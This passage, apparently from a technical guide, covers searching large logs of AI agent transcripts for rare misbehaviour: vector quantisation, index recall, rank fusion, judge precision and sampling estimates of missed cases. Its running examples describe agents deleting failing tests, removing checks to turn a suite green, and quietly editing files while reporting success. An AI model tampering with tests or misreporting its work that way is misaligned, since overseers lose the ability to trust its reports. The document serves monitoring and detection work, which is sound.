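A 1,024-dimensional embedding becomes 1,024 bits, or 128 bytes, and the log takes up 6.4 GB. According to *SAQ* (2025), each code also needs two ordinary numbers. *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (2026) counts eight bytes per code for these, which brings the total to 6.8 GB.

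The bits stand for a vector ō whose D numbers are all +1/√D or −1/√D. The search estimates the inner product of o and q as

⟨o, q⟩ ≈ ⟨ō, q⟩ / ⟨ō, o⟩

and puts the result into an exact formula for the squared distance between the original vectors:

‖x − y‖² = ‖x − c‖² + ‖y − c‖² − 2 ‖x − c‖ ‖y − c‖ ⟨o, q⟩.

Only ⟨ō, q⟩ requires new work for each passage, because the program computes ‖x − c‖ and ⟨ō, o⟩ when it builds the index.

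In an example with D = 4, the rotated passage vector is o = (0.7, 0.1, −0.5, 0.5). Its signs are +, +, −, +, so ō = (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) and ⟨ō, o⟩ = 0.90. For the rotated query q = (0.5, −0.1, −0.7, 0.5), ⟨ō, q⟩ = 0.80, so the estimate is 0.80 / 0.90 ≈ 0.89, compared with a true inner product of 0.94.

The estimate is unbiased, which means that its errors average out to zero over the random rotations. Gao and colleagues restate the guarantee on individual errors. With probability at least 1 − exp(−c₀ε²), where c₀ is a constant, the error is at most

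√(1 − ⟨ō, o⟩²) / ⟨ō, o⟩ · ε / √(D − 1).

The value of ⟨ō, o⟩ is nearly always close to 0.8, so the first factor is about 0.75, and the error shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. This holds for any data, including rare passages, but the proof relies on the random rotation. The search server Elasticsearch uses a variant without the rotation, so the proof doesn't cover it.

The extended version stores B bits for each number instead of one. In tests by Gao and colleagues, the error in the inner product stayed below 5.75 / (2ᴮ √D) more than 99.9% of the time. For 1,024 dimensions, that limit is 0.09 with one bit, 0.006 with five and 0.001 with seven. They also report that, without using the original vectors, index recall on their test data was above 95% with five bits and above 99% with seven. Product quantisation at the usual high compression often gives index recall below 80% unless the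 search also uses the original vectors.

| Storage for the example log | Bytes per passage | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 4,096 | 205 GB |
| RaBitQ, 7 bits per dimension | 896 | 45 GB |
| RaBitQ, 5 bits per dimension | 640 | 32 GB |
| RaBitQ, 1 bit per dimension | 128 | 6.4 GB |
| Product quantisation, 64 pieces | 64 | 3.2 GB |

These totals leave out the extra numbers stored with each RaBitQ code, which add 0.4 GB at eight bytes per passage.

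### Cells, codes and rescoring

A typical search picks the cells nearest to the query, uses the codes to estimate the distance to every passage in those cells, and keeps a shortlist of the closest passages. It then uses the original vectors to compute exact distances for the shortlist, a step called rescoring or re-ranking.

In the example log, opening 1,000 leaves of the vocabulary tree gives about 50,000 passages, whose one-bit codes take 6.4 MB. If the shortlist holds the best 20,000, rescoring reads 82 MB of original vectors, which can stay on disk. The 10,000 nearest then go to the judge, assuming each comes from a different transcript. Reading from disk slows each search, but an investigator who runs a few searches a day will hardly notice.

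Rescoring corrects the order of the passages on the shortlist. In the four-number case above, a shortlist of two would contain passages 1 and 2, and rescoring would put them in the right order. It couldn't recover passage 3, the second nearest, because its estimated distance was too large for it to make the shortlist. A shortlist of three would have included it. Rescoring also can't recover a passage in an unopened cell, or one that the encoder placed far from the query.

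A search can use RaBitQ's error limit, instead of a shortlist of fixed length, to decide which passages to keep. *RaBitQ-SSD* (2026) explains that the limit gives a lower bound on a passage's distance, so the search can discard the passage if even the lower bound is too far. Unlike the maxima that let a word index skip passages, this bound can occasionally be wrong. If it fails for one passage in 1,000, the search would lose at most about 10 of 10,000 true neighbours on average. With longer codes, the search can use the first bit of each number for this test and read the remaining bits only for passages that pass.

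An investigator could search a log of this size without cells, which would eliminate cell-boundary errors. Reading all 6.4 GB of codes from memory at 20 GB per second takes about a third of a second, and even if the arithmetic takes ten times as long, the search takes only a few seconds. Cells become necessary when the log is much larger or many people search it at once.

### Graph indexes

The main alternative to cells is a graph that links each vector to some of its near neighbours. The most widely used version, HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), arranges the vectors in layers. The bottom layer contains all of them, and each layer above has fewer vectors, with links that cover longer distances.

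A search starts in the top layer, moves from vector to vector towards the query until it can get no closer, and then drops to the next layer. In the bottom layer, it keeps a list of the vectors closest to the query so far and follows their links until the list stops improving. The length of this list, a setting called efSearch, determines how widely the search explores. The list must be at least as long as the number of results, so an investigator who wants 10,000 candidates needs a far longer list than a chatbot that looks up ten.

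Graph indexes are fast but need a lot of memory. If each passage in the example log has 64 links of four bytes, the links take up 12.8 GB, on top of 205 GB for the vectors. Codes can replace the vectors in a graph too, but errors in the codes then affect which links the search follows as well as how the results are ranked.

### Measuring index recall

You can measure index recall by running a sample of queries through both the index and an exact search and comparing the results. Exact search is slow for everyday use but practical for a sample, because one pass through the vectors can serve all the queries. A disk that reads 2 GB per second can read 205 GB in under two minutes.

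The test queries should resemble the searches that investigators will run. Passages from the log are convenient test queries, but they resemble the stored text more closely than a description such as "the agent hid a failed test" does. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Robustness* that query difficulty varied more on a collection of images searched with text than on collections where queries and stored items were alike. The test should also return as many results as investigators will request. Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis found that, with the same settings, recall fell substantially as the number of results rose from 1 to 100, so a test with 10 results may overstate recall for a search that returns 10,000.

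Measuring recall after each stage of the search shows which setting to change. If 9,400 of the 10,000 passages nearest to a query are in the opened cells and 9,100 reach the shortlist, rescoring will put those 9,100 ahead of everything else, so the final recall will be 0.91. Opening more cells could recover up to 600 passages, and a longer shortlist could recover up to 300. With a graph, the investigator raises efSearch instead. In either case, they repeat the test with higher settings until recall is high enough or the search becomes too slow.

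The test needs repeating as the log grows. *Building a research-software catalog with a coding agent* (Yoshimi, Terasaki and Yamada, 2026) describes a search tool for the documentation of materials-science software. Its hit rate is the share of test questions for which the right material appeared in the first five results. When the Japanese index grew from about 20,000 to about 73,000 passages, the hit rate fell from 1.000 to 0.950 with HNSW's search setting at the library's default of 100. Increasing the setting to 500 raised the hit rate to 0.990.

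The encoder and the passages stayed the same when the setting changed, so the recovered 0.040 in hit rate must have come from the index. The remaining 0.010 could come from the index or the encoder, since a larger collection also contains more passages that compete with the right one. On a later index of 49,485 passages in two languages, the same change raised the hit rate from 0.914 to 0.949 for Japanese questions and from 0.880 to 0.920 for English ones. With about 200 questions in each language, these gains amount to seven or eight questions each. The example log has nearly 700 times as many passages as the index of 73,000, so there is even less reason to trust a default setting there.

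Comparing an index with exact search can't reveal passages that never entered the index. Yoshimi and colleagues used a cleaning rule that deleted any text registered under more than one program, because they assumed shared text was boilerplate. Two programs had been registered twice by mistake, so the rule deleted every copy of their shared documentation. One of them lost all 22 of its installation pages and kept only 17 passages, compared with 183 after the researchers corrected the rule. The benchmark didn't detect the loss because it counted any passage about the right program as a hit. The researchers learned of it when a user asked how to install the software. Counting the indexed passages for each transcript would catch similar losses in a log.

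### The dispute over Recall@k

Recall@k treats a missed neighbour as a complete loss even if the search returns something almost as close in its place. Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis therefore propose comparing distances instead. If d_i is the distance from the query to the i-th true neighbour and d̃_i is the distance to the i-th returned item, then

Ratio@k = (1/k) Σ d̃_i / d_i.

The paper's measure, 1/Ratio@k, is 1 for a perfect result and falls as the returned items get farther from the query. If the true neighbours are at distances 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32 and the search returns items at 0.30, 0.33 and 0.34, recall is 0.33 but 1/Ratio@3 is 0.96.

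The paper compared recall with the ratio measure using five kinds of index on six datasets of up to 1.28 million vectors. At k = 100, HNSW needed an average of 9.4 times as many distance computations to reach a recall of 0.95 as to reach 0.95 on the ratio measure, and RaBitQ needed 2.5 times as many. This only shows that 0.95 is an easier target on the ratio scale. The paper's stronger argument is that lower recall hardly affects how well applications perform.

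To test this, they built artificial search results, because HNSW's recall was usually too close to 1 to give a range of values. At a recall of 0.4, each list of 100 images contained 40 of the true nearest 100 and the 60 next-nearest images after those 100. The table shows the share of images in the right class at this recall, divided by the share with exact search.

| Image collection | Right-class share, relative to exact search | 1/Ratio@100 |
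|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.974 | 0.967 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.978 | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 0.968 | 0.982 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.943 | 0.977 |

The CIFAR-10 result is weaker than it looks. Only 22.8% of the images that exact search returned were in the right class, so quality could not fall much.

For question answering, Llama 3.1 8B received ten passages per question, with the same kind of substitution. Across recall levels from 0.4 to 1, the average grade a language model gave the answers stayed between 9.13 and 9.19 out of 10 on HotpotQA, and between 8.66 and 8.73 on PubMedQA. The largest loss on any measure was 5.7%, in how similar the answers on one medical collection were to answers written from exact search results. These collections were small, with 3,358 to 78,675 passages.

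The study also tested SymphonyQG, which combines a graph with RaBitQ-style codes. Its recall was near zero in every configuration tested on SimpleWiki, a collection of 260,372 texts with 3,072 numbers per embedding. Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis suggest that so many dimensions distorted the codes and sent the search along the wrong links. That explanation is doubtful, because RaBitQ's error shrinks as dimensions are added, and RaBitQ without a graph reached a recall of 0.95 on the same texts. Whatever the cause, a search that fails this way may return items much farther away than the next-nearest ones, and the artificial tests don't cover that.

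### Substitutes in a search for rare behaviour

Even the mild kind of loss in those tests could seriously harm a search for rare behaviour. Suppose exact search would put 60 of the example log's 100 relevant passages in its first 10,000 results and another 5 in the next 6,000. An index with a recall of 0.4 might return a random 4,000 of the first 10,000, plus all of the next 6,000. It would then find 24 + 5 = 29 relevant passages on average. The investigator would lose more than half of the 60 that exact search would have found, even though the ratio could remain close to 1.

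A close substitute can be good enough for a classifier or a question-answering system, but rarely for an investigator looking for a few particular transcripts. The ratio measure is useful to her only when she needs some examples of a common behaviour, such as refusals.

Neither measure shows whether the missing items are the important ones. If an index returns 9,999 of the 10,000 nearest passages and the missing one is the only case of deception, recall is still 0.9999. If the missing passage was at a distance of 0.85 and its substitute is at 0.86, the ratio measure falls by about one part in a million. An investigator with a few confirmed cases can also check directly whether the index returns them for queries that should find them.

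Saving money is also a weaker reason to accept low recall here than in a commercial search service. A service that answers thousands of queries per second saves a lot of money by computing fewer distances. An investigator may run ten queries a day and spend $100 per query having a judge read the candidates, so an index search nine times slower would add little to the bill.

### The worst queries

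An index can also have high average recall and still find none of the nearest vectors for some queries. Wang and colleagues tested six indexes on four collections of about 10 million vectors each. On the web passages of MS MARCO, the graph index DiskANN had an average recall of 0.9 for the ten nearest passages. It found all ten for 76.6% of queries and none for 4.8%. ScaNN, which uses cells and codes, had the same average recall but found none for about 0.9% of queries.

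To make such failures visible, Wang and colleagues propose reporting the share of queries that reach a minimum recall δ:

Robustness-δ@K = (number of queries with recall of at least δ) / (number of queries).

DiskANN found at least one of the ten nearest neighbours for 95.2% of queries, and ScaNN did so for 99.1% (δ = 0.1, K = 10). Graph indexes such as DiskANN usually do better than cell-based indexes such as ScaNN when the threshold δ is high. On a collection of images, at the same average recall, graph indexes found at least nine of the ten neighbours for up to 81% of queries, compared with 73% to 76% for the two main cell-based indexes.

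In several of HNSW's failed queries, the search entered the wrong part of the graph, where every link led farther from the query, and stopped without reaching the true neighbours. A cell-based search opens several cells around the query and usually finds at least some of the true neighbours. Puck, an index that adds a graph to its cells, failed completely on 3.4% of the MS MARCO queries.

These failures affected question answering. With both indexes at an average recall of 0.9, answers based on ScaNN's results were correct 75.8% of the time, and answers based on DiskANN's 74.0%. DiskANN needed a recall of 0.96 to match ScaNN. These results are compatible with the steady grades that Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis found, because they lowered recall to 0.4 for every question, so no question had a recall of zero. A language model can apparently write a good answer from four of the ten best passages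 and six close substitutes, but not when the search misses the relevant region altogether.

An investigator depends on individual queries more than a search service does. If 4.8% of queries return none of their true neighbours and she searches for 20 behaviours with one query each, there is a 63% chance that at least one search fails this way, and she could then conclude that the behaviour is absent. The 63% figure is probably too high for a search that returns 10,000 results, since Wang and colleagues found fewer very low scores with 100 results than with 10. Rewording a failed query may not help much, because similar wordings may lead to the same wrong part of the graph.

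Even if none of the 200 test queries fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. So before reporting that a search found no cases, an investigator can rerun the query as an exact search over the full vectors and send any new candidates to the judge. The exact search takes a few minutes for the example log.

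## Confirming candidates and estimating what was missed

A word search and a vector search of the same log return different lists of candidates, and most candidates on each list will be harmless. The investigator has to merge the lists, decide how far down to read and have a judge check the candidates she keeps. She must then estimate how many cases both searches missed.

### Merging word and vector results

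Adding the two kinds of score directly would make little sense. A cosine similarity is never above 1, while a BM25 score has no fixed maximum and tends to grow with the number of query words. Reciprocal rank fusion ignores the scores and uses only each passage's rank. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, define it as

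RRF(d) = Σ 1 / (k + r(d)),

where the sum runs over the lists, r(d) is the rank of passage d in a list, and k is a constant that they set to 60. A passage that is missing from a list usually gets nothing for that list.

Suppose that searches for "deleted test" give three passages these ranks.

| Passage | Word rank | Vector rank | Score, k = 60 | Score, k = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Test failed so I deleted the test" | 1 | 30 | 0.0275 | 1.03 |
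| "I deleted the old log and then ran the slow test again" | 12 | 12 | 0.0278 | 0.17 |
| "removed the flaky check, suite is green now" | none | 2 | 0.0161 | 0.50 |

With k = 60, the harmless passage about the log ranks first, because placing 12th on both lists scores slightly higher than placing first on one and 30th on the other. With k = 0, a top rank on either list counts for much more, so both tampering passages rank above the harmless one.

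Cormack and colleagues merged 30 rankings of a standard collection and found that the choice of k hardly mattered. Mean average precision was 0.2072 with k = 0, 0.2145 with k = 60 and 0.2098 with k = 500, while the best single ranking scored 0.2016. Across all their early tests, fusion beat the best single system by 4% to 5% on average. The only ranking that clearly beat fusion was made with a person's help.

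An investigator usually has two rankings to merge instead of 30, and there the evidence is less favourable. Bruch, Gai and Ingber (2022), in *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval*, merged one word search with one vector search on nine collections. They gave each search its own k and found that values tuned on one collection worked poorly on others. They also object that ranks discard information, since a passage far ahead of its nearest rival gets no more credit than one barely ahead. Their preferred method keeps those distances. It rescales each search's scores to run from 0 to 1,

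s′ = (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min),

and then adds them with a weight α between 0 and 1:

α · s′_vector + (1 − α) · s′_word.

This weighted sum did better than rank fusion both on collections like those used to train the encoder and on unfamiliar ones. A few queries with known answers were enough to set α. The best value depends on the material. *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026), which describes a system for answering biomedical questions, gives the word scores a weight of 0.6 because that worked well on validation data. An investigator who has confirmed cases of other behaviours in the same log can use them to set α. If she has none, rank fusion is a reasonable default.

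Rank fusion can place a case too low when only one search finds it. If each list has 10,000 passages, a passage ranked last on both lists gets a score of 2/10,060, the same as a passage ranked 4,970th on one list and absent from the other. So if only the vector search finds a paraphrased report of tampering, and ranks it 6,000th, the report ends up behind every passage that appears on both lists. Bruch and colleagues computed the missing score for any passage that only one search had returned, which reduces this problem for the weighted sum. The investigator can also skip merging and send both lists to the judge. Together they contain at most 20,000 transcripts, which cost $200 to read.

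### How far down the list to read

The judge can read the candidates in rank order, in batches of 1,000. At one cent per transcript, each batch costs $10. If the batch ending at rank 10,000 produced two cases, the next will probably produce one or two more at $5 to $10 each, which is cheap. A fixed similarity score is a poor cutoff because 0.6 may be high for one query and low for another.

Lawyers also have to decide when to stop looking in technology-assisted review, in which software ranks documents by their likely relevance to a lawsuit. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) distinguishes rules that estimate recall from a random sample, rules that change the review process to make recall easier to estimate, and rules of thumb. Stopping after an unproductive batch is a rule of thumb, and it works badly for cases that the software ranks no higher than chance.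 If 30 such cases were scattered evenly through the rest of the example log, about 997 of every 1,000 batches would contain none of them.

*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes a common rule in which reviewers use a sample to estimate recall after every batch and stop the first time the estimate exceeds their goal. Because estimates fluctuate, the first one to pass the goal is likely to be too high. It is safer to fix the stopping point in advance or to check the result with a fresh sample afterwards.

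### A limit of ten and an eleventh address

An investigator's system may apply other cutoffs besides the one she chooses. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about cyberattacks from security logs. Prepared queries first summarise the logs in Elasticsearch, for example by listing the addresses that appear most often in alerts. The system then embeds the summaries, retrieves the seven closest to each question and gives them to a language model.

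The researchers tested the system on 17 malware incidents. In one, involving the Gozi malware, the summaries kept only the top ten items in each field. The attacker had directed infected machines from more than ten command-and-control server addresses, and the system dropped the eleventh without warning. Raising the limit fixed the problem. The Gozi log contained only 897 events, so the size of the collection didn't cause the omission. A limit on a list sorted by frequency is especially bad for finding rare behaviour because it removes the rarest items first.

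Other limits in the same system had larger effects. For one incident, retrieving seven summaries instead of three raised the recall of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from 50% to 100%. For the largest incident, increasing the maximum prompt length from 20,000 to 60,000 characters raised recall from 27% to 98%. The logs were security logs rather than records of model behaviour, but a transcript search has the same kinds of limits. The search program should record each time it reaches a limit, so that the investigator knows whether the results were cut off.

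More candidates did not always help. Claude's average recall rose from 39% with one summary to 94% with seven and stayed there with fourteen, while the smallest model's fell from 72% with five to 67% with fourteen. These models received all the summaries in one prompt and had to combine them. A judge that reads each transcript separately doesn't have to do this, so a longer list takes more computation but doesn't make its individual verdicts worse.

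### What the judge confirms

The judge needs a written definition of the behaviour, often called a rubric. Transluce's *Search and Clustering* describes this process in Docent, a tool for searching agent transcripts. The user first filters the transcripts, for example to those in which the agent failed its task, and a language model then checks them against the rubric. Transluce warns that judges apply rubrics literally and inconsistently, and that behaviours such as cheating are easier to recognise than to define. Docent can revise a rubric using verdicts the user has marked as wrong. Transluce no longer recommends this as the main way to use the tool, but an investigator can apply the same idea by hand. She should then test the final rubric on transcripts not used to revise it.

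Suppose an exact run of the merged search would put 74 of the example log's 100 cases in its first 10,000 results. An index with 95% recall returns about 70 of those 74, if it misses cases at the same rate as other passages. A judge that recognises 90% of real cases confirms 63. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,930 harmless candidates, it adds about 99 false alarms, and precision is 63/162, or 39%.

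The same judge would confirm 90 cases if it read the whole log, but it would also produce about 100,000 false alarms, for a precision of 0.09%. At five minutes per transcript, people could check the 162 flagged candidates in 13.5 hours, while checking 100,000 would take more than 8,000 hours.

In general, if a share p of the transcripts are cases, and the judge flags a share s of the cases and a share f of the others, then

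precision = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p)).

When p is much smaller than f, nearly everything the judge flags is a false alarm. The search helps by raising p from 0.001% in the log to 0.7% among the candidates.

A judge's precision in a balanced test is therefore a poor estimate of its precision in a search. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) compared an automated judge of harmful answers with one author's labels for 200 responses. The judge agreed with the labels on 80% of the responses, its precision was 81.1%, and it caught 76.0% of the failures. These figures imply that 96 of the 200 responses were failures and that the judge wrongly flagged 17 of the other 104. With the same error rates on the 10,000 candidates, a judge would confirm 53 cases and raise about 1,600 false alarms, so its precision would be 3%.

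The assumed false-positive rate of 1% may also be too low for these candidates, because the search selects transcripts that resemble the behaviour, and a judge is most likely to get those wrong. The investigator should measure the rate on harmless candidates from the search instead of on random transcripts. If the rate is 3%, there are about 300 false alarms and precision drops to 17%.

### Recall at each stage

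The losses multiply, so behaviour recall is 0.74 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 63%.

| Stage | Cases left | Share kept at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 100 | |
| First 10,000 results of an exact search | 74 | 74% |
| Returned by the index | 70 | 95% |
| Confirmed by the judge | 63 | 90% |

A perfect index would raise the final number only from 63 to 67. With the same index and judge, a query and encoder that put 90 cases in the first 10,000 would raise it to 77. In a real log the investigator doesn't know the first number in the table, but she can still find out at which step known cases are lost.

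Cadet and colleagues sorted their system's misses in a similar way. Some indicators were never retrieved because no query covered them, some were retrieved but exceeded a size limit, and some reached the language model, which misread them. The first group needs new queries and the second a larger limit. A better model can help only with the third, because it never receives the evidence in the other two. In one incident, GPT-4 gave the name of a machine's account instead of a person's, and adding a few words to the question fixed the error.

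### Confirmed cases as new queries

The 63 confirmed cases can serve as queries for a second round, since a missed case may be unlike the original description but close to a confirmed one. Retrieving the 200 transcripts nearest to each confirmed case gives at most 12,600 new candidates, which would cost $126 to judge. The real cost should be lower because many of the lists will overlap.

Broadwater and Broadwater tested how well similarity to known failures predicts others. They gave 5,694 prompts to two small models, collecting five answers per prompt in one run and 150 in a separate run. With Qwen 2.5 7B, 4,923 prompts produced no harmful answer in the first run, but 790 of them produced at least one in the second. They then ranked the apparently safe prompts by average similarity to the five most similar prompts that had failed in the first run. The top tenth of the ranking contained 2.40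 times as many hidden failures as a random tenth for Qwen and 1.68 times as many for Google's Gemma 3n E4B. A trained classifier did slightly better, with 2.54 and 1.87 times as many.

Similarity helped, but about three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures ranked outside the top tenth. The ranking used only the prompts. An investigator's search can also use the model's behaviour, so it should do better. It needs to do much better, because her 10,000 candidates are only a thousandth of the log.

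Searching with examples works poorly for finding unfamiliar forms of a behaviour. So a round that finds nothing new suggests only that the investigator has found all the tampering of the kinds she has already seen.

### Sampling the transcripts that the search did not return

After the search, 9,990,000 transcripts remain unread. Lawyers estimate what such a remainder contains by reading a random sample of it, a procedure called an elusion test. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* defines elusion as

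elusion = FN / (FN + TN),

where FN is the number of relevant documents that the review missed and TN is the number of irrelevant ones that it correctly left out. Multiplying the rate in the sample by the size of the remainder gives an estimate of how many were missed.

The test works well when relevant documents are fairly common. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, published by ACEDS, a professional body for electronic evidence in lawsuits, gives an example with 150,000 documents, about 3% of them relevant. Reviewers read 1,078 of the discarded documents and find three relevant ones. With 95% confidence, the discard pile contains between 60 and 810 relevant documents. The review has found about 4,000, so its recall is between 83% and 99%.

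A US patent case shows how the test performs when relevant documents are rarer. Deal Genius, one of the parties, read a sample of 2,397 of the about 590,000 emails that its search terms had missed and found two relevant ones, a rate of 0.08%. At the other side's request, it then tried one more search term, which returned 28 documents, all relevant and none in the sample. In *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute Re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* (2023), the court-appointed special master, Favro, applied the sample's rate to a remainder that had by then grown to 662,502 and estimated that about 530 relevant documents were still missing. Favro concluded that the low elusion rate might be misleading and ordered the company to review the results of another term.

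The order was sensible, but the 28 documents don't show that the sample was flawed. A random sample of that size had only about an 11% chance of containing any of them. The 95% interval around the estimate of 530 runs from about 70 to 2,000, so a further search was likely to find something. Favro mentions an elusion rate of 2% as a possible benchmark below which the parties might agree to stop searching. In the example log, a search that returned nothing would meet that benchmark, because its elusion rate would be 0.001%.

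Suppose the investigator reads a random sample of 3,000 of the 9,990,000 unreturned transcripts and finds no cases. If a share p of the unreturned transcripts are cases, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is at least 5% as long as p is no more than about 3/n, which is 0.1% here. The 95% upper confidence bound is therefore about 10,000 missed cases. The search has confirmed 63 cases, so its recall could be as low as 63/10,063, or about 0.6%.

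To show that no more than 100 cases are missing, she needs a sample of about 300,000 transcripts that contains no cases. Even then, the guaranteed recall is only 63/163, or 39%. The judge can read the sample for $3,000, but it will wrongly flag about 3,000 transcripts, which people will need 250 hours to check at five minutes each. If the remainder contains 30 cases, the sample has about a 60% chance of including at least one. If it includes exactly one, the limit on missed cases rises from 100 to about 160.

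Measuring recall to within five percentage points with 95% confidence is impossible at this prevalence, because it takes a random sample containing about 385 relevant transcripts and the whole log has only 100. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* notes that the required sample size is inversely proportional to prevalence, which makes the method too expensive in many settings.

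Cases can also be missed among the returned transcripts, when the judge rejects them. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers accepted and rejected. In the example, the judge rejected seven real cases. If the investigator overlooked them, she would compute a recall of 63/93, or 68%, instead of 63%, even if she knew that the unreturned transcripts contained exactly 30 cases. If she also mistook the 99 false alarms for cases, she would get 162/192, or 84%.

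### The calculation for a behaviour in one transcript in 1,000

A behaviour that appears in one transcript in 1,000 has 10,000 cases in the same log. A list of 10,000 candidates would be too short, so suppose the investigator pays $1,000 to judge 100,000 candidates and each stage keeps the same share of cases as before.

| | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the log | 100 | 10,000 |
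| Candidates judged | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Cases confirmed | 63 | 6,327 |
| False alarms | 99 | 930 |
| Precision | 39% | 87% |
| Missed cases compatible with a clean sample of 3,000 | about 10,000 | about 9,900 |
| Lowest recall compatible with that sample | 0.6% | 39% |
| Clean sample needed to limit missed cases to the number in the log | about 300,000 | about 3,000 |

The sample of 3,000 gives almost the same upper limit on the number of missed cases in both columns. The lower limit on recall is much higher for the more common behaviour because the search found 100 times as many cases of it, so the same number of missed cases would be a smaller share of the total.

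A larger sample is also useful here, even if it contains some cases. The remainder contains 2,970 cases, so a sample of 30,000 would contain about nine. Finding nine gives a 95% interval of roughly 1,400 to 5,600 cases in the whole remainder. Recall is then between 53% and 82%, not counting the cases that the judge rejected. Judging the sample costs $300, and people need 25 hours to check about 300 false alarms.

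### Sampling more heavily near the top

For the rarer behaviour, the investigator can read more of the transcripts that ranked just below the cutoff, where missed cases are most likely. She can do this with stratified sampling, which divides the remaining transcripts into groups and samples each at a different rate. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator then counts each case she finds as 1/π cases, where π is the probability she had of reading that transcript, and adds these up to estimate the total. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023) cites earlier work in which this estimator estimated the prevalence of relevant documents more accurately than uniform sampling did.

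Suppose she reads one in ten of the 990,000 transcripts ranked between 10,001 and 1,000,000, and one in 1,000 of the 9 million below them. She would read 108,000 transcripts at a cost of $1,080. If 27 of the 30 missed cases are in the upper group, she should find about three of them. Counting each of the three as ten would give her the correct estimate of 30. A uniform sample of the same size would probably contain none of the missed cases.

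The estimate is right on average for any ranking, as long as every transcript has a known, nonzero chance of selection. But it is only stable if the lower group contains almost no cases. A single case found there counts as 1,000, which raises the estimate from 30 to 1,030. If she finds none, the lower group could still contain 3,000 cases. A uniform sample of 108,000 with no cases in it would have limited the missed cases in the whole remainder to about 280. Stratified sampling therefore gives a better estimate than uniform sampling if the ranking is good, but a weaker guarantee if it isn't.

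Importance sampling applies the same idea to each transcript separately. The chance of selection can rise smoothly with the transcript's similarity to the query, and each case is weighted by the inverse of its chance. This method makes the same assumption and has the same danger, since a case with a very low score gets a very large weight.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use importance sampling to answer a different question, which is how likely a model is to produce a rare kind of text at all. Direct sampling of a sufficiently rare event almost always gives an estimate of zero. They therefore sample from an altered distribution p* that makes the event more common, and weight each text x by

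w(x) = p(x) / p*(x),

where p(x) is the model's own probability of producing it. To get such texts, their program takes an existing one, cuts it at some point and has the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favours high or low values of a chosen measurement.

Dorman and colleagues tested this on an eight-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, measuring the readability and probability of the text. A program can calculate either one with very little compute. Deception has no such formula, so a judge would have to score every attempt, although the researchers suggest that a measurement that is easier to compute and correlates with the target could guide the sampling. The method also needs access to the model and a fixed set of prompts. It can't count the cases already in a log, but it may help a developer estimate how often a behaviour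 would occur in far more sessions than the log contains.

### Planted cases

To measure recall, the investigator can add transcripts that she knows show the behaviour, run the whole search and count how many it returns. If it returns 40 of 50 planted cases and the judge confirms them, the measured recall is 80%, with a 95% interval of 66% to 90%. She needs the same number of planted cases whether the behaviour occurs in one transcript in 100,000 or one in 10. She can also see which stage of the search dropped each missed case. She has to remove the planted cases before counting real ones.

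Recall measured on planted cases applies to real cases only if the real ones are as hard to find, and they are probably harder. An investigator who writes both the query and the test cases will tend to use the same ideas in both, and perhaps the same words. A language model that invents transcripts of cheating may make the cheating more obvious than it would be in practice. Real cases discovered without this search, for example through a user's complaint or an incident at another company, are better tests, though they lean towards conduct that people notice. Planted cases are most convincing when they show a problem, because a search that misses half of the easy cases probably has even lower recall on the real ones.

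### Comparing independent searches

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking a catch, releasing it and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same arithmetic works for two searches. If one finds n₁ cases, the other finds n₂, and m cases appear in both, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m.

Suppose that the word search found 28 of the 63 confirmed cases, the vector search found 56, and 21 were found by both. The estimated total is 28 × 56 / 21, or about 75 cases, which implies that 12 are missing when the true number is 37. The formula assumes that cases found by one search are no more likely than other cases to be found by the second, which is rarely true. Either search can easily find an agent that writes "I deleted the failing test", but an agent that quietly edits a file and reports success is hard to find with both. The searches therefore overlap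 more than independent ones would, which makes the estimate too low.

An estimator by the statistician Anne Chao allows for some cases being harder to find than others. Suppose that, across several searches, f₁ cases turn up in only one search and f₂ turn up in exactly two. The number that every search missed is then at least about f₁² / (2f₂). The estimate rises with f₁ because finding many cases only once suggests that there are others the searches missed. If f₁ = 20 and f₂ = 10, the searches probably missed at least 20 cases.

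*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses two versions of this estimator to decide when reviewers can stop. In ordinary technology-assisted review, the software chooses each document based on earlier decisions, so there are no separate searches to compare. The paper therefore introduces a new way of selecting documents. In simulations, the method reached its recall targets with less reading than other methods based on estimates. But no estimator can count cases that every search is certain to miss. If all the searches use the same encoder and passages, they may all miss a lie that is only visible across several passages.

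For a behaviour as rare as the one in the example, planted cases are the best first test because they take little effort and show where the search fails. A stratified sample can then check the region just below the cutoff. The investigator still needs the clean uniform sample if she wants to state a limit on missed cases that doesn't depend on her encoder or on her idea of what the behaviour looks like. Developers who review random sessions as part of their monitoring already have some of such a sample.

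### How judge errors bias the estimates

All these methods rely on someone deciding which transcripts are cases. If the judge decides alone, its errors affect each method differently.

| Method | Uncorrected false alarms | Cases that the judge fails to recognise |
|---|---|---|
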